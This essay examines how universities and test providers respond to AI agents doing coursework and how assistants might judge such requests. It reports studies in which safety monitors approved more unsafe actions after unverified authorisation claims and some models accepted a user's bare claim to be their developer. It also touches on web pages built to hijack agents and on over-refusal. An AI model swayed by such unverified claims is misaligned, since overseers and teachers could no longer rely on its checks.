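The committee was sceptical of technical fixes. It called current lockdown browsers, which stop students from opening anything else during an exam, "buggy, error-prone" and preferred exams with a human supervisor in the room. It also opposed capping the number of A grades, because fiercer competition would make AI more tempting.

These are proposals. When MIT released the report on 25 August, its faculty leadership told instructors there were still no Institute-wide requirements on AI policies for classes that autumn, according to MIT's *AI use policy and resources for instructors* (2026). Few other universities share MIT's advantages. Its students live on or near campus, and it can afford to hire people to talk to them.

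### Princeton, Stanford and Queen's

Since 1 July 2026, Princeton has required supervision for all in-class exams. Under the honour code of 1893, teachers left the room and students had to report any cheating they saw. Phones had made cheating harder for classmates to notice, and WHYY's *Princeton ends century-old tradition of unsupervised exams amid AI concerns* reports that students feared being named and harassed online if they reported someone. *Princeton University Had This Rule for 133 Years* (Shibu, 2026) reports that about 30% of seniors surveyed admitted to cheating.

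Only one faculty member voted against Princeton's return to proctored exams, but students were divided. A survey of 806 students found 50.1% in favour and 44.9% opposed (Bonette, 2026, *After 133 Years, Princeton Is Going Back to Proctoring Exams*), a small gap which could be chance. Some graduates wrote in to mourn the loss of trust. They have some reason for regret, since Dawson and colleagues cite strong evidence that students cheat less under honour codes. Supervising exams also doesn't stop students from using an agent to write take-home papers.

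In April, Stanford University (2026) updated its honour code and its guidance on supervising exams, but didn't make supervision compulsory because teaching and assessment vary so much between courses. Professors asked where they would find enough rooms and how supervision would work for students who need special arrangements.

The Canadian rule that handing a whole assignment to AI counts as ghostwriting is an interpretation of existing rules. In a statement published by mid-May 2026, Queen's University calls an agent's coursework "functionally indistinguishable from contract cheating", which the university already banned. A student breaks the rules by delegating the work, whether to a person or to software. A teacher's permission to use generative AI doesn't cover agents, although a course may teach students to set up an agent and judge its work.

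Queen's University expects that most teachers, in most courses, won't be able to identify unauthorised use of agents afterwards. It therefore asks teachers to reconsider whether unsupervised online assessments should count towards a grade, but encourages using them for feedback. Queen's University's *Designing Your Course AI Use Statement* also suggests wording for course outlines that instructs students not to let outside tools log in with their university credentials. Such a rule makes the expectation clear to honest students and makes proven cases easier to punish, but Corbin and colleagues say that this kind of instruction can't secure an assessment.

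### Accountants, lawyers and language tests

Test providers lose less than universities do by returning to in-person exams, because they teach little and their candidates usually come for one sitting. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), which has more than half a million students worldwide, introduced remote exams during the pandemic but decided to end them from March 2026, except in special circumstances. Its chief executive, Helen Brand, told the Financial Times that cheating methods were improving faster than safeguards.

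The LSAT, the main admission test for American law schools, has also moved away from remote testing. The Law School Admission Council, which runs it, stopped online testing in mainland China after October 2025 because of organised cheating. From August 2026 it moved almost everyone else to test centres, keeping the remote option for people with certain medical needs or extreme difficulty in reaching a centre. Both bodies had years of experience with remote supervision and strong commercial reasons to keep it, so their decisions are better evidence of its weaknesses than a critic's opinion would be. Neither decision was mainly about AI agents; stolen questions and human helpers were already problems.

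People still take the Duolingo English Test at home. Candidates show an identity document and take the test in the company's own software, while their computer's camera records them and a phone records the desk. Human reviewers check the recording with the help of AI before the company releases a score. The test costs about $70, while its main rivals often cost $200 or more, and candidates don't have to travel to another city or country to take it, which helps poorer applicants. But nobody outside the company seems to have measured how many cheats the checks miss, so universities that accept the score have to rely on Duolingo's own account of how well they work.

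Since about 2024, Coursera has offered its partners stronger checks, including remote proctoring, a lockdown browser and AI-led questions about a student's submitted work. The partner decides which of these checks a course needs, and a short certificate may still depend on little more than an honour code, which seems proportionate for a six-hour course. Users have also reported finding requests on Coursera's quiz pages for AI assistants not to answer.

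Microsoft, one of the largest providers of IT certificates, requires candidates for most of its professional exams to prove who they are and take the exam at a test centre or at home with a remote proctor. Holders have then been able to renew each year through a free, open-book online assessment without supervision. An agent that can take a Canvas quiz could presumably take that assessment too. The first exam is still evidence that the holder once had the skill, so the weakness matters most to employers who treat the renewal as proof of current knowledge.

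### What each method verifies and costs

No assessment method verifies everything that people relying on a credential would like to know. The table compares the main methods and their rough costs. The estimates are based on staff time at $40 an hour, one invigilator watching 25 students for three hours, and half an hour for each oral exam, including notes and changeover. The remote proctoring figures reflect typical commercial prices, which vary considerably.

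| Method | What it verifies | Cost per student | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-person exam | Who is answering, and what they can do alone in a few hours | About $5 for supervision, plus the room and marking | Hidden devices, impersonators, narrow tasks |
| Oral exam | Who is speaking, and whether they can explain and defend their work | About $20 with one examiner, $40 with two | Nerves, examiner bias, leaked questions, difficult scheduling |
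| Remote proctoring | That someone who matches an identity document sat at the computer and did nothing visibly wrong | About $5 to $30, plus marking | Missed cheats, false flags, intrusion into the home |
| Process records | How a document took shape | About $7 for ten minutes of reading | No proof of who did the thinking, and misleading for students who dictate or draft on paper |
| Six secured orals across a degree | Whether a graduate has the degree's main skills | About $120 over the whole degree | Gaps between milestones, poor fit with flexible degrees |

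On these assumptions, an oral exam in each of 24 courses would cost $480 per student, four times as much as six milestone assessments. For a university with 30,000 students on three-year degrees, the difference would be about $3.6 million a year. A large university could pay that, but it would also have to find the examiners.

Process records such as version histories cost little, but they can't establish who did the work the way an invigilator can. MIT's committee recommends version histories for more limited uses, such as spotting an assignment that appeared within minutes when it should have taken hours.

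### Oral exams at scale

How much staff time oral exams add depends on the marking they replace. Examining 200 students for half an hour each takes 100 hours. If the orals replace essays that take 25 minutes each to mark, they save 83 hours of marking and add only 17 hours overall. If they replace a multiple-choice quiz marked by computer, they add the full 100. Many universities require a second examiner for important orals, which adds another 100 hours in either case.

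In late 2025, Panos Ipeirotis, who teaches at New York University's business school, tried replacing the human examiner in oral exams with AI. A voice agent questioned 36 students about their projects and cases from class, for an average of 25 minutes each, and three language models graded the transcripts. The exams cost about $15 in total, or 42 cents a student. One human examiner would have needed 15 hours for the conversations alone.

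In a survey afterwards, 83% of students found the format more stressful than a written exam and only 13% preferred it, although 70% agreed that it tested what they really understood. The first version of the examiner also asked several questions at once, which is hard to follow by ear. The trial shows that AI oral exams can be very cheap, but it doesn't show how accurate their grades are, because it covered one small class and had no independent measure of what each student knew. An AI oral exam taken at home also needs supervision, like any other home exam, because another AI could be supplying the answers.

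Even a good oral exam with a human examiner measures some things the course didn't set out to teach. Fluent, confident speakers may score higher than their knowledge justifies, and the examiner can't mark anonymously. Examiners can reduce these problems by asking everyone comparable questions and scoring the answers against written criteria. If the exam only has to confirm that students understand their own essays, a pass or fail is enough, and an awkward manner matters less.

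### Remote proctoring

*AI has exposed weaknesses in university assessment*, the e-Assessment Association's reply to Policy Exchange, argues that identity checks, online invigilation and secure software can make assessment trustworthy outside an exam hall. The association represents the field that builds and uses such systems, so it has an interest in this conclusion. *Modality does not equal risk* reports broad agreement among Australian universities that online invigilation is an "unwinnable arms race".

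The best-known controlled test supports the sceptics. Researchers at the University of Twente in the Netherlands had 30 computer science students take an exam under Proctorio, a program that records students and flags suspicious behaviour, and asked six of them to cheat. Proctorio flagged none of the six, and a person who checked the recordings caught one. The sample is small, and a system that catches 40% of cheats would miss all six about 5% of the time. The students were also unusually good with computers, and the software has changed since the results appeared in 2021. Most of the students still thought that being watched would deter cheating, and deterrence may be much of the benefit of such software.

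Proctoring software also flags some honest students. In 2022, Deborah Yoder-Himes and colleagues reported that one system at an American university had flagged students with darker skin more often than others, although they found no sign that these students cheated more. That year, a federal judge also ruled that Cleveland State University had violated a student's constitutional rights by having him scan his bedroom with a webcam before a chemistry test.

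Constantin (2026) points out in *MIT report says AI can complete almost any undergraduate assignment it sets* that European law is stricter about monitoring students than about students cheating. The EU's AI Act classes AI systems that monitor students for forbidden behaviour during tests as high-risk. Their makers will have to manage each system's risks, document its accuracy, keep logs, and design it so that a person can overrule it. Universities that use such a system will have to assign trained staff to oversee it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027.

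A separate ban, in force since February 2025, stops schools and universities from using AI to infer students' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, so software may not mark a candidate as suspicious because their face looks anxious. The high-risk rules don't apply to human invigilators who watch by webcam without AI, though data protection law still covers the recordings. The rules do apply to AI examiners, because the Act also treats systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. A university in the EU that copied Ipeirotis's oral exams to decide real grades would eventually have to meet similar duties.

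### Students who can't come to campus

Teachers of online courses raise the hardest objection to secured assessment. One of them, who teaches health management to postgraduates, explains it in *What does it actually mean to secure an assessment?*, a post on the blog of HERDSA, an Australasian society for research on higher education. His students live in several time zones, and many have never visited the campus. Most work, many in health services, and they fit their studies around shifts and children. They can't all attend an exam hall, or even join a video call at a fixed hour, and he thinks universities have mostly written the standard advice for students unlike his.

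Millions of American students take only online courses, so an abrupt return to exam halls would shut some of them out of higher education. But these students also need employers to trust their degrees.

Dollinger's *We credential them, but we've never met them* describes three arrangements that a group of Australian experts proposed for online degrees. Students can sit supervised assessments at approved places near home. An accredited supervisor can observe and assess them at work. Or they can stay fully online and have regular live conversations with the same teacher over a long period. A teacher who has talked to a student every fortnight for a year would notice if somebody else turned up, and would have a fair idea of what the student understands. Dollinger considers the riskiest design to be a fully asynchronous degree with unconnected courses, where the only check is a separate, remotely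 proctored online exam for each course.

Each arrangement excludes some students. Approved exam venues help a student in a small town more than one who can't leave home. The teacher on the HERDSA blog notes that supervision at work is no use to students without a job in the field, including many international students. Live conversations require a fixed time, and Lodge and colleagues warn that digital assessment must also deal with deepfakes, which are AI-generated video or audio that imitates a real person. For a working parent, however, four appointments a year with a choice of evenings are much easier to manage than weekly classes.

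Disabled students need exceptions to the usual exam arrangements, and these can still be supervised. A university can provide a quiet room, extra time, a scribe or an invigilator who visits the student at home. ACCA and the LSAT both kept a remote route for people who need it. Some cheats will try to use that route, so the provider has to supervise it well, but it can afford to spend more per person when only a small share of candidates test remotely. Refusing all exceptions would make the results less valid as well as less fair, because they would no longer show what disabled candidates can do.

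### What a timed exam misses

Securing assessments can also narrow what a course teaches. The e-Assessment Association points out that an exam held in a hall may confirm a candidate's identity but test memory more than understanding. Lodge and colleagues worry that teachers will fall back on timed tests because these are familiar and easy to secure, and that existing inequalities will get worse. A three-hour exam cannot show whether a history student can develop a good research question from a month in an archive.

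Supervised assessment can take forms other than a three-hour written exam. Students could work on a long problem over several supervised sessions in the kind of room MIT's committee proposes. Examiners could also allow AI and test whether students notice its mistakes, which would suit jobs where people use AI every day. These formats cost more than an ordinary exam, so they make most sense for a few important assessments in a degree.

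Another option is to supervise only the first stage of an assignment. In Voice-First Written Assessment, a format proposed by Kelly Webb-Davies and colleagues, students first talk through their ideas under observation, then develop them into an essay, using AI if they like. The teacher checks whether the essay plausibly develops what the student said, and interviews the student only if the connection is unclear. If one student in ten needs a 15-minute interview, a class of 200 would require five hours of interviews, in addition to the time the first stage takes.

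If only supervised work counts, some students will hand the homework to an agent and discover in the exam what they don't know. The Turkish experiment by Bastani and colleagues suggests that many won't notice earlier. A short supervised test a few weeks into the course, worth almost no marks, would show them this while they still had time to do the work themselves.

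## How the views judge particular requests

Someone who would leave coursework to the user and someone who would have assistants decline it can still agree about most of what students ask for. So can people who want each course to set the rules for agents that identify themselves, and people who would rather change the assessment. Where they disagree, it is usually over facts that an assistant can partly find out by asking six questions:

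1. Does the step count towards a credential?
2. Does the credential claim that its holder personally knows or can do something?
3. Who relies on it, and what could go wrong if it is false?
4. What do the rules that the assistant can see allow?
5. Can the user undo the action?
6. What does the user say about the request, and how much of that can the assistant check?

If the answer to either of the first two questions is no, the assistant can usually help, because nobody will receive a false statement about what the user knows. The answer to the third determines how careful the assistant has to be. Under OpenAI's current rules, its models should account for the foreseeable consequences of their actions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). When safety training is faked, those consequences include an injury to a colleague.

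By default, OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec gives no authority to instructions in the web pages an agent reads, which protects users from pages designed to hijack the agent. An agent therefore doesn't have to obey a quiz notice that forbids AI, but the notice is good evidence that the teacher will assume any submitted answers were produced without it. An agent that answers the quiz anyway helps to mislead the teacher. A line allowing AI in the quiz instructions, which students normally can't edit, is stronger evidence of permission than a classmate's post in the course forum.

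The rules on authority have changed little since then. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the 2025 text with the October 2026 one and found that the order in which models rank instructions is fundamentally the same. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases. Some of the eight requests below are easy too, but small changes to the facts make them harder.

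| Request | User decides | Assistant declines graded work | Course decides | Change the assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take an ungraded practice quiz | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the teacher blocks agents | Yes |
| Do an assignment in a course that permits AI | Yes | Yes, within the permission | Yes, within the permission | Yes, if supervised work checks the same skills |
| Take a quiz for a teacher testing her own course | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, and redesign the quiz if the agent passes |
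| Enter answers that a disabled student dictates | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in supervised exams too |
| Complete yearly workplace safety training | Yes | No | The employer decides, within the law | Replace the quiz with a practical check |
| Earn an online certificate for a job application | Yes | No | The course provider decides | Verify the holder or expect employers to ignore it |
| Write and publish a discussion post in a degree course | Yes | No | The teacher decides | Give the marks for live discussion instead |
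| Answer questions in a nursing licence exam | Yes, at the user's own risk | No | No | No, and supervise the exam |

The "user decides" column gives the simplest form of that view. Someone who thinks users should decide only what affects no one else would change the last four answers to "no".

### Requests on which the views mostly agree

An assistant can complete a practice quiz that earns no marks, because the result isn't used as evidence of what the user knows. It might mention once that the user would learn more by trying the questions first. That fits the new Model Spec, under which, as Mowshowitz reads it, a model should warn people about a poor choice without overruling them. The assistant should still check the page, because some teachers give a few marks for finishing the practice.

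When a course permits AI, the assistant needs to know what the permission covers. At Queen's University, permission to use generative AI doesn't extend to agents, while a teacher elsewhere may want students to use them. If an assignment page allows AI drafts that students acknowledge, the assistant can write the draft and the acknowledgement, but it shouldn't assume that the permission also covers a quiz in the same course.

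A crude rule is most likely to hurt the teacher who tests her own course, since her request looks exactly like a cheat's. The agent can tell them apart by the account. Canvas lets teachers preview a course as a "test student", and a quiz taken there gives no real student a grade. If the agent can see that it is in the preview, it should take the quiz and report which questions it got right. If the page looks like an ordinary student's, it can reply: "I can't tell whether this quiz counts for someone. If you open it in the student preview, I'll take it there." The word "test" in the request isn't enough. A passage of the Model Spec that Mowshowitz quotes requires models to treat side effects as real, even in an apparent simulation, unless someone explicitly instructs them otherwise.

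A disabled student who dictates the answers has chosen them, which is what the grade is supposed to measure. The agent should act like an exam scribe. It reads out the question and every option, enters the one the student picks, reads it back and waits for permission to submit. It mustn't ask "Are you sure?" only when the answer is wrong. Blind people interviewed for *Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of agents that operate desktop software, wanted this kind of control. One said, "I want it to ask me before clicking something important." Another wanted to hear where they were, what the options were and what to do next. On a scored quiz, the agent can tell the student where they are, read out the options and help with the buttons, but it can't recommend an answer. If the student asks it to pick the right option for question 7, it should leave the question blank and tell the student it has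 done so.

The assistant doesn't need proof of a disability for any of this, because typing dictated answers misleads nobody unless the test is meant to measure typing.

At the other extreme, nearly everyone would refuse to let an agent answer questions in a nursing licence exam, because patients rely on the result. Supervision should keep the agent out anyway, but if an assistant is asked for help during the exam, it should stop discussing the content until the exam is over. Even explaining how to calculate an infusion rate, which is good tutoring the week before, may amount to giving the answer during the exam. Beforehand, the assistant can set and mark practice questions and plan the revision.

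### Requests that divide them

An employee may ask an agent to complete this year's safety module because it is the same as last year's, and may be right about that. Someone who leaves the choice to users would let the agent finish it, and someone who wants the platform to decide would ask the employer. But other people rely on the completion record, even when the module has no quiz. A box marked "I have read and understood this" then takes the place of a graded step, and the agent shouldn't tick it for an employee who hasn't read anything.

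A good assistant could still save the employee most of the time the module takes. It could compare this year's text with last year's, list the changes and ask the employee a few practice questions about them. It could also look for a way to test out of the module and, if there is none, draft a message asking the manager for one. The employee would then answer the official questions in a few minutes.

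The online certificate is a harder case because the user has volunteered that it is for a job application. It is fairer to apply the same rule to everyone working towards the certificate, and to help freely with a version of the course that awards none. If an assistant declined only when users mentioned a job, it would penalise honesty, and users would soon learn to leave the job out. However, under a single rule, someone who is only curious and will never show anyone the certificate will also have to answer the scored questions themselves or go without it.

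The assistant can find out what the job applicant already knows, teach them the rest in less than the advertised six hours and leave the scored questions to them. It can also help them build a small project to show the employer, with an honest note on what the AI did. Both options are better than a false certificate, and many employers would probably learn more from the project than from the certificate.

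The main problem with an agent writing the discussion post is that it deceives classmates. A classmate who writes three paragraphs in reply has spent an evening talking to software while believing it was a fellow student, and deleting the post later doesn't undo that. This would be a deception even in an ungraded forum, so the rule about graded steps is too narrow here.

The agent could publish a post labelled as AI-written in a class discussion without fooling anyone, and a teacher who studies human and machine arguments might ask for one. But the post wouldn't show what the student thinks. In an ordinary course, the agent should summarise the thread, point out where two classmates disagree and ask the student which of them is right. If the course allows help with wording, the agent can tidy the student's reply.

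### Weighing a wrong yes against a wrong no

Honest and dishonest users often send an assistant the same request. Suppose 100 people ask an agent to answer the questions on a page and submit the answers. The page belongs to a short online course, shows points and has no rule on AI. For 70 of these people, the submission would mislead nobody, perhaps because they are testing the course or will never show anyone the certificate. The other 30 will use the certificate as false evidence of a skill.

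Suppose refusing one honest user does 1 unit of harm and one false submission does *H* units. Complying with everyone then does 30*H* units of harm, through the 30 dishonest users, and declining everyone does 70, through the 70 honest ones. Asking one question, such as whether anyone will rely on the result, interrupts each honest user, which does 0.1 units of harm. If half of the dishonest users lie and get the work done, the total is 7 + 15*H*. Doing everything but the graded step gives honest users an explanation and practice but no finished quiz. If that does 0.4 units of harm to each of them and produces no false submissions, the total is 28.

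| Harm of one false submission (*H*) | Comply | Ask one question | Do all but the graded step | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 | 10 | 28 | 70 |
| 1 | 30 | 22 | 28 | 70 |
| 3 | 90 | 52 | 28 | 70 |
| 30 | 900 | 457 | 28 | 70 |

Complying is best when *H* is below about 0.47, asking is best from there up to 1.4, and leaving out the graded step is best above that. These numbers are invented, but the order would stay the same even if they changed quite a lot. An assistant should comply when little depends on the result, ask when a moderate amount does, and leave out the graded step when a lot does.

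The best policy also depends on how much honest users lose when they are wrongly refused. If they had no other way to get the work done, each might lose 10 units instead of 1. Leaving out the graded step would then mean a loss of 280, and asking would be better until *H* reached about 18.

Requests to complete a scored quiz in a student's university account come from a different mix of people. If 95 of the 100 are dishonest, leaving out the graded step does only 2 units of harm, while asking does 0.5 + 47.5*H*. Asking is then better only if *H*, the harm from one false submission, is less than about 0.03 units, which is hard to believe for a university grade. The agent should therefore leave out the graded step without asking.

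Flat refusal is never the best policy in the table because the harm from partial help is set at zero. In the first example, refusal is 42 units worse than partial help, so it becomes the better policy only if partial help does more than 1.4 units of harm per dishonest user. That could happen in a live licence exam but is unlikely when the agent is explaining last week's statistics lecture.

The weakest assumption is that half of the dishonest users lie. If they all learn which answer gets the quiz done, asking the question is 7 units worse than complying and stops none of them. The assistant should then either comply or leave out the graded step, depending on *H*.

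The burden of interrupting honest users is also uncertain. *Affora* (2026), a study of interfaces for AI agents, found that extra confirmations made tasks more work for the agents, but it didn't measure whether the confirmations made the tasks safer. People may not mind well-timed confirmations. In an experiment with 48 participants, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming an agent's work partway through a long task reduced the task's completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it.

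A wrong refusal can offend users as well as waste their time. Users interviewed about mental-health chats for *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) said they felt insulted and watched when a chatbot misread them as a risk, and wanted it to ask what they meant first. A student who is refused help with a quiz has less at stake but may well feel the same way. The refusal does less harm if the user can correct the misunderstanding with one sentence. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) introduces a test of whether a model becomes helpful again once the user explains a harmless purpose. A company that tests its agent on coursework should measure this as well as the first refusal.

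*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) found that a model's standing instructions mostly change how readily it refuses, and do less to help it tell harmful requests from harmless ones. If a company instructs its agent to be careful with coursework, the agent will therefore probably stop more honest users as well as more cheats. To tell them apart, the agent needs better information, such as the points shown on the page or the type of account. The paper also includes a sensible instruction to ask the user a question only when the missing fact could change what the model should do.

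### "My professor said it was fine"

An assistant can't check with the professor when a user says AI is allowed, but it also can't treat every such claim as a lie, since many courses do allow AI and teachers make exceptions by email. In *TrustMI*, Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026) studied how assistants handle claims they can't verify. They define trust as the assistant's willingness to make itself vulnerable to the user, which it does when it acts on a claim that may be false. They built 2,000 conversations, each with two possible replies that helped with the same request. Only one of the two depended on the user's claim being true.

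The design of those conversations suggests that an assistant can help a student even if it distrusts the student's claim that the professor allowed AI. Explaining standard deviation is harmless whether or not the claim is true. The assistant needs to judge the claim only when deciding whether to answer the scored question.

How much weight a claim of permission deserves depends on who tends to make it. Suppose every honest user claims permission and half of the dishonest ones do. In the short online course, 70 of the 85 people who make the claim are honest, or 82%. In the university quiz, only 5 of about 52 are, or roughly 10%, compared with 5% of everyone who asks. The claim is therefore a decent reason to help with the course but almost no reason to help with the quiz.

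Models can give unverified claims of authorisation too much weight. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) tested nine open models as safety monitors, which approve or block actions proposed by other AI systems. Adding an unsupported statement that someone had authorised the action raised their average approval rate for unsafe actions from 53% to 74%. Telling monitors to reject unverified authorisation didn't reliably fix this, because some still approved risky actions and others began to block legitimate ones.

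Hu also found that when small models compressed their notes for later use, they often kept a claim but dropped the fact that nobody had checked it. This happened in 36% to 90% of notes, depending on the model. An agent working on a course for months could make the same mistake. A student might say in September that AI is probably fine, and by November the agent's notes could read "AI permitted in this course". An agent should record where a permission came from and check the course's own page again before relying on it.

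Questioning the user more closely doesn't provide proof either. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) told five models that the user had helped to develop them, and all five rejected the bare claim. The researchers then asked each model to verify the claim by questioning the user. Claude declined, and ChatGPT asked questions but maintained that good answers could show knowledge, not identity. Qwen, Mistral and Llama accepted the user as a developer, although they had received nothing but more text. The study demonstrated this mistake but didn't measure how often models make it. An assistant that quizzed a supposed teacher about the syllabus would make the same mistake, since any student can read a syllabus.

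An agent has an advantage over a chatbot because it can look for evidence that doesn't come from the user. It can open the assignment page or the course's AI policy, or check whether the account has a teacher's controls. If the page forbids AI and the user claims an exception, the agent can say: "The instructions are to work alone, so I'll leave the answers to you. If your teacher posts the exception in the course, I can follow it." This reply doesn't accuse the user of lying, but a student with a genuine private exception will have to message the teacher, which is usually a small inconvenience.

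Some cybersecurity researchers would ignore what users say about their purpose. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, found that three leading models refused one request but complied with another that asked for the same actions, because the two were introduced differently. They propose judging the action by how much of an attack the model would carry out, how much damage it could do, how much skill it takes, how much it would help defenders and how often legitimate users ask for it.

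Most of this reasoning also applies to coursework. An agent that takes a whole quiz carries out nearly all of the deception, and honest users seldom need an agent to do that in a student account. But an agent can't judge a coursework request by the action alone, because whether the action is dishonest depends on what the teacher permits. Having an agent complete a quiz can be cheating in one course and assigned homework in another, whereas deleting a company's security logs can do the same damage whatever the reason.

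### A scored quiz in the middle of a larger task

Many students will ask an agent to catch them up on week 6 without mentioning a quiz. The agent will open the lecture, summarise two readings and then reach a ten-question quiz worth 20 points. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that agents should fill in details the user left out while carefully controlling real-world side effects. Whether "catch me up" includes the quiz is one of those details. The student may not know that the quiz exists, so the request isn't evidence that they intend to cheat, and the agent has no reason to abandon the rest of the work.

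Agents can stop partway through a task. *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025) describes a simulated case in which an agent gathered public information about a person and a company, then refused to create a false identity for contacting them and proposed an open, consent-based approach instead. The researchers picked this run as an example, so it shows that such behaviour is possible, but not how common it is.

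The usual advice is for an agent to ask the user before taking a risky step. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends confirmation when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope of the task, and submitting a quiz can be all of these. However, confirmation won't stop a student who wants the agent to take the quiz. The agent should ask about decisions that belong to the student, such as whether to start with the reading or the practice questions.

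*SEAM* (2026) provides the best evidence on this problem. It tested agents that discover partway through a task that completing it would do harm. The researchers returned agents to the point just before they committed to the action, then asked some of them whether they should go ahead. The question reduced harmful confirmations by 5 to 12 percentage points and completion of harmless tasks by less than 3.

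The question reduced harmful confirmations by 17 to 27 points when the warning sign was on the page in front of the agent, but changed almost nothing when the agent had read it several steps earlier, in the email that set the task. An AI policy in a syllabus that the agent opened twenty pages ago may therefore have little influence when the agent reaches the "submit" button. Teachers who want agents to notice a rule should repeat it on the quiz page, and agents should reopen the course policy before they act on anything graded.

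Even when the relevant fact was on the page, the agents in *SEAM* answered that they should stop in only 29% to 45% of the harmful tasks. A scored quiz is easy to recognise, so a company shouldn't rely on the model's judgement alone to catch one. Fixed code could pause the agent whenever a page shows both points and a button that starts or submits an attempt. The model could then work out whether it is in a teacher's preview or entering dictated answers.

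The agent has to pause before it opens the quiz. On many course platforms, opening a timed quiz starts the clock, and if the student has only one attempt, an agent that opens the quiz to check whether it counts may use up that attempt. An agent that notices the quiz is worth points only after filling in some answers should tell the student which ones it entered, so that the student can clear them. It also shouldn't pass the quiz to a second agent. According to Mowshowitz, the new Model Spec rules out delegating to get around a restriction.

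In the week 6 example, the agent would finish the summaries and then tell the user, "There is also a 20-point quiz due on Friday, with one attempt. I haven't opened it. Would you like some practice questions first?"
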